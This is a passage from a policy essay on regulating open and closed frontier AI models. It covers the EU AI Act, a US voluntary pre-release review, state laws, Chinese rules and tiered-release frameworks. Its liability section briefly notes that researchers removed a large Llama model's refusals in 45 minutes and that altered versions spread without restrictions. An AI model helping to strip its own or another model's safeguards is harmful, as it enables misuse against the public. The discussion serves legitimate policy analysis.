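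Open models lose the exemption if they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add other models to the list. The developer must then evaluate the model, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good security. Tse and colleagues note that these duties apply to openly licensed models too. Training X took thirty times the threshold amount of computation, so its developer has these duties whether or not it publishes the weights.

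Those duties are easier to carry out for a closed model. If somebody used the closed version of X in an attack, the company could find the evidence in its records, whereas with the open version it might learn of the attack from the news. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, acknowledges this problem. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the Code tells open developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that use their models.

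Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For X's developer, 3% would be $60 million. A withdrawal order would work well against the closed version, because the company could switch it off for European customers. For the open version, the order could stop official downloads, but people could keep using the copies they already had.

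### A voluntary American review that few people have read

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary pre-release review of frontier models' hacking ability. Officials develop a classified test, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or mention open models.

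Officials finished the detailed framework on 1 August and described it to selected companies three days later. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defined a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities that posed a national security risk, but did not clearly define either condition. It also said that nothing in the framework should restrict open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy.

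Under this definition the government might review the closed version of X but not the open one, which is easier to misuse. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration wanted more American open models after the summer's alarm about Chinese ones. A voluntary scheme also requires cooperation, which Washington could hardly expect from Chinese companies. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a lobbyist says the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The unlikelihood of Chinese cooperation explains why the framework would not cover K3, but not why it left out Meta and other American developers of open models.

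The exemption was in doubt from the start. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials at the same August meeting said they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that open models would come under the framework once they reached frontier level, which would leave weaker open models exempt.

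The White House had not published the framework when CBS News asked about it in September. On 13 October, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered. The latest public evidence therefore shows an exemption in August and a reported plan to narrow it, but doesn't confirm that the change took effect.

### Three state laws

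Three states have gone further than the federal government and made some duties compulsory.

| Law | In force from | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
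| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

California and New York count a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. X's developer would therefore have to follow both laws, whether it released the model as open or closed. California's law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and smaller companies that train such a model have lighter duties. In New York, the penalty for a first violation can be up to $1 million.

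None of the three laws requires developers to get permission before publishing weights. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect weights from theft, but only weights they have not released. Like SB 1047, it excludes harm from information that people could get from public sources other than AI models.

The reporting rules produce less information about open models, for the same reason as in Europe. Short deadlines help little if the developer never hears about the incident. Illinois's audits could be more useful, since an auditor can check before release whether the company tested the model without its refusals. An audit of the company's procedures alone would not reveal how dangerous the model is.

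A draft federal bill could override all three of these laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft's sponsors developed a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with members of both parties. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, the bill's requirements increase with the size of the developer and include published descriptions of models and plans for managing risk. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in a House committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take office in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

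### China's rules

China's main binding rules, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, apply to services that companies offer to the public in China. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment, and its operator must register the algorithm with the authorities. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the measures cover both open and closed models but deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with unexpected abilities in advanced models.

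X's developer would have to satisfy the censors if it offered a chatbot in China. China's measures exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they are poorly suited to controlling a file that anyone abroad can download.

Guidance from TC260, China's national committee for cyber-security standards, deals with open models more directly. Tse and colleagues report that it calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. The guidance, last updated in September 2026, is not binding. As far as anyone has shown, Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 was the company's own decision.

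*Beyond the Binary* suggests that the Chinese government could still restrict open releases if it comes to see China's best models as a national advantage and does not want to give them to rivals. Such a restriction would slow the spread of strong open models more than any US or EU law, at least while Chinese companies produce the best ones.

### Two proposals for tiers

The third position, deciding openness by tested risk, exists mostly as voluntary proposals. *Beyond the Binary* came out in February 2026, though its authors finished the text in July 2025. It describes these levels of access:

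- Anyone can download most models.
- Only researchers with verified credentials can download a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value.
- Other researchers can experiment with such a model in a *sandbox*, here meaning a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.
- Some future models may be too dangerous for any of these forms of access.

A model moves to a stricter level if wider release has not been shown to be safe. The report recommends that government AI safety institutes set the thresholds with experts in fields such as biology. It also recommends *safety cases*, structured arguments that combine precise claims about a model with supporting evidence.

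The report sets no thresholds itself, so two developers could follow it and reach opposite decisions. It also compares verified downloads to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to sensitive data. Such a system can punish a researcher who shares the data, but punishment helps little once a model's weights are online, as LLaMA's leak in 2023 showed. The sandbox protects the weights much better, but it prevents some research that needs direct access to them.

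The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework of November 2026, by Tse and colleagues, is more specific. It sorts models into zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is acceptable, even from versions that others have altered | Publishes the weights with documentation and collects reports of problems |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and hosting sites | Releases the model in stages, to vetted users or through an API |
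| Red | The model crosses a "red line" for a particular danger | Suspends or postpones release and evaluates the model again |

The red lines come from a companion framework and cover cyber attacks, biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control, while "yellow lines" give an earlier warning. To set the margin of safety for an open model, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after expert tampering, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the combined risk from the first three exceeds what society can absorb.

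A developer must also test again after any important change to the training data, later training, design, tools or form of release. This rule is valuable because a developer that tested only new base models would have missed the large improvement in hacking from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, which share the same base.

The framework relies on an overall judgement of the four factors rather than a formula for combining them, so a company that strongly wants to publish could simply judge society to be resilient. Resilience also varies from place to place, but once the weights are published, people everywhere can download them. A bank in Singapore might cope with attacks using X while a rural hospital elsewhere could not.

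A related weakness is that the framework sets the amount of testing by comparing an open model with the best closed model. Open models that exceed it get a full outside audit, and those well below it get lighter checks. X scores 20% and the best closed model scores 30%, so X's developer might argue for light checks. But attackers who want privacy would compare X with the best open model, which scores 12%. The framework partly corrects for this by treating open models as dangerous at a lower level of ability than closed ones.

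The yellow zone is the hardest to apply because its measures depend on controlling access, and that control ends if the developer later publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release but do not say which zone it belonged in. If a developer stages a release without deciding in advance what result would stop it, the yellow zone only delays publication. The problem is worse if a model turns out to belong in the red zone after release, because the developer can no longer suspend anything. Under the framework, other parts of the AI ecosystem must then respond.

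### Foreign releases and existing copies

A government can enforce its rules against a company that has staff, customers or assets in its territory. The EU could fine a Chinese developer that sells services in Europe, but would find it harder to collect a fine from one that only posts free weights. Blocking the official download page would inconvenience ordinary users more than a criminal who got a copy elsewhere. The bans on Chinese models that American officials discussed in July would have had the same limitation.

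Criminal law applies to people who misuse a model, wherever the model came from. Trump's June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors don't need power over Z.ai or Meta to do this, but investigators first have to identify the attacker, who may live in a country that won't extradite suspects.

Licences are a weaker tool. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military work even though their licence prohibited it. A court order against one known user would not affect anyone else who had the weights.

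### What hosting sites can do

Tse and colleagues expect much of the checking of users to be done by the companies that distribute or run open-weight models. A download site such as Hugging Face could ask people to identify themselves before downloading a model, and a company that runs a model can also monitor how people use it.

A rule for companies that run models would reach people who can't afford the hardware to run a large model themselves, if it applied to every host above a certain size. It would also reduce privacy for customers who choose open models to keep an AI company from reading their requests.

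Removing dangerous versions from download sites is harder, since people can rename a file and upload it again. Tse and colleagues report that altered versions often appear without the original restrictions on use. Developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights, and researchers can sometimes work out which original model a version came from. Someone with enough skill can defeat both methods, but the methods would help sites find copies uploaded by careless people.

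### Who is responsible for an altered model

Tse and colleagues treat it as unsettled who should be liable when someone unconnected to the developer removes a model's refusals and another person uses the altered model in an attack. SB 1047 would usually have held the original developer responsible, which its opponents thought unfair. Holding the person who altered the model liable seems fairer, but that person may be anonymous or have no money.

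Under EU rules, someone who changes a model becomes responsible as its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines suggest treating a change as significant if it used more than a third of the computing that trained the original model. For X, a third would be 10²⁶ calculations.

Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing than the EU's figure. Researchers needed 45 minutes to do it to a large Llama 3 model, which implies something like 10¹⁸ calculations. Even if X needed ten thousand times as much, that would be a ten-thousandth of the EU's figure. The computing test therefore misses the change that matters most for misuse. The Commission can look beyond this test, but a rule based directly on whether someone had removed safeguards would be clearer.

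A rule against weakening a model's refusals should allow legitimate work. Security researchers remove refusals so they can study attacks, and a hospital may weaken them by accident while training a model on medical notes. The law could distinguish between altering a model privately and publishing a version designed for misuse.

### Whether review periods favour large companies

The length of the American review was negotiated. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allows 30. If a company leads its rivals by 120 days, a 90-day review takes up three-quarters of that lead, a 30-day review a quarter, and a 14-day review about an eighth.

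A fixed delay also costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. A startup with $60 million in the bank and monthly costs of $10 million, whose only product is its new model, would spend a sixth of its money during a 30-day delay and half during a 90-day delay. A company such as Google would still have income from its other products.

Yet many smaller companies may never face the review. Axios reported that the August framework would probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems and exempt open models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some people thought the exemption for open models could help companies trying to catch up by giving them fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Both could happen, because the review could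 delay the leading companies' releases while its approval attracted customers to them. Which effect is larger would depend on how much cautious buyers, such as banks, value the approval.

Secrecy more clearly favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials showed the White House's framework to a selected group that mostly excluded smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* adds that companies might not volunteer for a review they know little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Trahan, who wants more oversight than Thierer does, also objected to the secrecy and argued that the work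 "belongs in a civilian agency".

The reported rules would also limit employees' access to a model during the 30 days. This could slow a leading company's research as well as its sales, because such companies use their newest models to build the next ones. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to slow companies in this way. Under the American framework, the slowdown would be a side effect of a security review and would affect only companies that volunteered.

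No single review period suits every danger. Automated hacking tests can take days, while the 2025 laboratory trial of AI help with biology took months to run and report. Instead of setting a fixed period, Congress could set the required tests, publish as much about them as security allows, and let a developer release its model as soon as it passes. The government could pay for a small company's tests, but a startup would still have no good way to prepare for a classified hacking test it can't see.
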